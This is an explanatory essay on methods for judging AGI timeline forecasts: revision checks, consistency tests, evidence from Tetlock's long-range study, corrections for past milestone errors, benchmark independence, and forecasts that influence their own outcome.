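Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of revisions to a forecast's average date could be very likely for someone who updates correctly, so judging the revisions requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster said they were. The expected sum of squared changes in the average date equals the variance of the original forecast. A forecaster with a standard deviation of 15 years should therefore expect squared changes that add up to 15² = 225, as nine revisions of five years each would.

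The largest published shift is in Metaculus forecasts of AGI, which fell from about fifty years away in 2020 to about five in 2025, moving the date from about 2070 to about 2030. If these were average dates, a forty-year shift would be ordinary for a forecaster whose standard deviation was also about forty years, and AGI forecasts with long tails can easily be that wide. The shift would be strong evidence against a forecaster who had given a narrow range around 2070.

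Comparing different summary statistics can also make a forecast appear to change when it hasn't. According to Longterm Wiki, several newspapers compared the most likely year in *AI 2027* with its authors' later medians, which exaggerated how much the authors had changed their minds.

### Questions with linked answers

A forecaster's answers can also be checked against each other. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030 and a 25% chance by 2035. This is the same kind of contradiction as in the superforecasters' answers about economic growth. Replacing both with 27.5% improves the combined Brier score whatever happens:

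| Outcome | Score of 30% and 25% | Score of 27.5% for both |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 1.053 | 1.051 |
| AGI between 2030 and 2035 | 0.653 | 0.601 |
| No AGI by 2035 | 0.153 | 0.151 |

Contradictions between a forecaster's answers prove that the forecast could be better, but consistent answers may still be badly wrong. For example, a forecaster who puts the chance of AGI at 0% for every year is consistent, however likely AGI is.

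Other consistency checks are less obvious. A harder milestone can't be more likely by a given date than an easier one that it includes. Metaculus forecasts come close to breaking this rule by placing superintelligence before general AI, though the odd tests in the general AI question partly explain this. Researchers can also ask a panel to forecast AGI's arrival twice, once assuming that it arrives this century and once without that assumption. For any date this century, the probability from the first forecast, multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives this century, should equal the probability from the second.

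Revisions should also be consistent with one another. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This is the milestone at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The change was mainly due to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI.

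Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that this is evidence about automating AI research, not about later milestones. The project's forecast of a 35% to 65% chance before 2028 is for one of those later milestones, Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Sceptics usually expect the delay between the automation of AI research and that milestone, for example because data is hard to collect in other fields.

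Suppose, with made-up numbers, that METR's estimate doubles your estimate of the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, from 30% to 60%. If you think there is a 50% chance that broad expertise would follow by the same date, your chance of both rises from 15% to 30%. If you think there is a 10% chance that it would follow, your chance of both rises only from 3% to 6%. Tadepalli is right that METR's estimate gives a sceptic little reason to change the 10%, though it should rise somewhat, because an earlier Superhuman AI Researcher would leave more time for broad expertise to follow.

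Another check is to ask the same question in different ways and see whether the answers agree. In the AI Impacts surveys, AI researchers' answers did not. Language models are easier to test because they can answer hundreds of versions in separate sessions, with no memory of earlier answers. If a model gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2040 in one session and a 75% chance of no AGI by 2040 in another, the second answer implies a 25% chance of AGI, 15 points below the first. The average is 32.5%, but the gap is a reason to trust that average less.

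### How other long-range forecasts have done

The best available test of long-range forecasting comes from world politics. Philip Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups estimated the chance that certain countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also estimated the chance that certain borders would change or regions secede. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last deadline passed in 2022.

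| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Increase in Brier score per year of horizon | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Experts on nuclear weapons beat both the other forecasters and a rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, a figure nobody could have known in advance. Experts on borders did no better than non-experts, though both groups beat the rule. Knowing a subject therefore helps with some long-range questions but not others, and there is no way yet to tell whether it helps with forecasting AGI.

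Forecasts were less accurate 25 years ahead than 5 years ahead, with Brier scores worse by about 0.04 for nuclear weapons and 0.10 for borders. Part of such an increase is unavoidable. If 23% of borders change over 25 years at a steady rate, about 5% change in the first five. Someone who knew only these rates would score 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.05 on the five-year questions and 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.18 on the 25-year ones. The score worsens by 0.13 without any loss of skill, because an event with a 23% chance of happening is harder to predict than one with a 5% chance.

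Combining forecasts helped most for 25-year forecasts. At 5 and 10 years, the best method assumed that forecasters held different information, but at 25 years a simple average did slightly better. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters' disagreements about the distant future are mostly random error. If this is also true of AGI forecasts, it is another reason to prefer simple averaging to extremizing.

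The forecasters also had to compound risks over time. If the risk stays constant, a 10% chance in five years implies 19% in ten years and 41% in 25. They usually raised their estimates too little as the period lengthened. Tetlock and colleagues report that the nuclear experts came closest to this constant-risk formula and were also more accurate, which suggests that consistency and accuracy go together, but the effect of expertise on consistency was not statistically significant in their regression. The formula is also a poor standard for AGI, because most forecasters think the yearly chance is changing.

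The researchers acknowledge that the study has serious limits. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects where change was uncommon but not extremely rare, whereas AGI has no comparable history of cases.

The study's questions about nuclear war are closer to AGI in this respect. Nuclear experts thought a war was less likely than the other forecasters did, and because none happened, they scored better (0.01 against 0.06). If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, they would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73). A good record on an event that hasn't happened yet can therefore turn bad as soon as it does, including the record of everyone who has so far been right each year that AGI would not arrive.

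Older forecasts provide little more evidence. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for collections of forecasts covering at least ten years and found it hard to learn much from them. Few forecasters stated probabilities, and most studies had no simple baseline for judging how difficult the questions were. A 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 could be judged right or wrong depending on whether a chess program counts.

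Muehlhauser also found that expert accuracy declined less in Tetlock's earlier work than people suggest when they say it falls to chance after about five years. His practical lessons apply to AGI questions too. Forecasters should state probabilities, and organisers should plan how to settle a question decades later, since even an official statistic may no longer exist by then.

### Checking the inputs

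A forecast built from a model includes claims that can be tested before its final date. Cotra's biological anchors model, for instance, depends on the growth of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an analysis that found that both Cotra and Davidson, who built a later model, had underestimated this growth.

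An error in the assumed growth rate can move a forecast date by years. Suppose AGI needs a million times more effective compute than developers use today. Reaching that level takes 12.6 years if effective compute triples every year, but six if it grows tenfold a year. Forecasters can check the growth rate and correct it within a year or two. They can't use the same check to test the millionfold target, which is usually less certain than the growth rate.

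Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as more robust signals than predictions of a specific year. They rate a signal on how consistent and independent it is, not how well it has predicted AGI.

### Correcting a date for past errors

If a group's milestone forecasts have been too slow, it is tempting to move its AGI date earlier by the same proportion. The idea is similar to Platt scaling, but it adjusts waiting times instead of probabilities. Suppose a group made these three forecasts on the same day:

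| Milestone | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years | 5 years | 0.50 |
| B | 8 years | 6 years | 0.75 |
| C | 6 years | 2 years | 0.33 |

The geometric mean of the ratios is (0.50 × 0.75 × 0.33)^(1/3) ≈ 0.5. If the same group predicts that AGI will arrive in 20 years, the corrected forecast is about 10 years.

Three milestones are too few to make this precise. The logarithms of the ratios have a standard deviation of 0.41. If they follow a bell curve, the 80% interval for the average ratio runs from 0.32 to 0.78. AGI is a single new case that can differ from the average, so its interval is wider:

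0.5 × e^(±1.89 × 0.41 × √(1 + 1/3)), or 0.21 to 1.21

Here 1.89 is the value from Student's t-distribution for three observations. The corrected wait for AGI is therefore 10 years, with an 80% interval from about 4 to 24 years, which includes the original estimate of 20 years. The interval does not account for the group's own uncertainty about that estimate.

Even this calculation makes AGI look too close, because it omits milestones that haven't happened yet. Suppose the group also predicted that milestone D would take four years, and it still hasn't arrived after six. Its ratio is at least 1.5. Including it raises the average ratio from 0.5 to at least 0.66, and the corrected wait for AGI to at least 13 years.

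AGI may also not be comparable to the milestones. If forecasters missed all three because they underestimated computing power, and AGI depends on computing power too, the correction makes sense. If AGI instead depends on collecting data from workplaces or on an idea that nobody has had yet, the past errors provide little information about it. Sarma and colleagues point out that an AI that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what the other 20% require.

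Forecasters may also have corrected themselves already. Todd says he fixed two mistakes by the end of 2025 and his later forecasts were more accurate. Halving the waiting times in his current forecasts because of his errors in early 2025 would correct the same mistakes twice. The same applies to Metaculus, whose AGI date has moved years earlier since many of the overly slow milestone forecasts were made.

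The direction of the correction isn't stable either. Alexander judged the 2016 survey's milestone forecasts to be about right overall, so a correction based on them would have been close to zero. By Todd's rule of thumb, what AI company leaders expected in six months took six to 18, so a correction would lengthen their timelines. Sarma and colleagues report that some of these leaders expect AGI within one to four years. Multiplying by one to three gives one to 12 years, but this applies a rule about events months away to an event that may be years away.

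This kind of correction is best used to widen a forecast's range and perhaps shift it modestly. A handful of related milestones provides far too little evidence to justify halving every waiting time.

### Who measures progress

Corrections also depend on accurate records of what AI has achieved. Sarma and colleagues worry that AI companies are too involved in some of the measurements. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's results. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking but released a substantially different version to the public.

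An inflated score would make a milestone appear to arrive early, and using that score to correct a forecast would make AGI look closer. This is less of a concern where other evidence supports the same conclusion. AI has since solved many open mathematical problems, so access to FrontierMath's solutions can't explain the general progress in mathematics.

Sarma and colleagues also note that single teams built most of the influential AGI forecasting models and that other researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce them. They want forecasters to be independent of the companies whose futures they predict. But company staff know things that outsiders don't, so excluding them would lose information. A better arrangement is to record insiders' forecasts, disclose their interests and have someone else judge the outcomes.

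### Forecasts that change the outcome

An AGI forecast can affect when AGI arrives. A forecast of early arrival may attract money and researchers, which would speed up development, or it may alarm governments into slowing development down. A forecast of late arrival may discourage investment. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies began to plan around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

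A forecaster can still be accurate when publishing a forecast changes the chance of the event, by allowing for that change. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2035 is 20% plus a quarter of whatever probability a well-known forecaster publishes. Publishing 20% would make the true chance 25%, so the forecast would be too low. The published probability p matches the true chance when p = 0.20 + 0.25p, which gives about 26.7%.

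A sudden reaction is harder to handle. For example, governments might restrict AI if the published chance of AGI exceeds 50%, and the true chance might be 20% with restrictions and 70% without them. Publishing 50% or less would then make the true chance 70%, and publishing anything higher would make it 20%, so no published forecast could be right. One forecast among many probably has a small effect, but nobody has measured how much AGI forecasts influence investment or policy.

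Sarma and colleagues add that a shared forecast can be useful even if it affects events, because it helps companies and governments coordinate safety research and other preparations. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks, so a popular date can spread without new evidence.

Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by stating how they assume people will react, as the AI Futures Project does when it assumes no deliberate slowdown. If governments do slow AI development, AGI arriving late won't count against the project's dates, but nobody will be able to score those dates.
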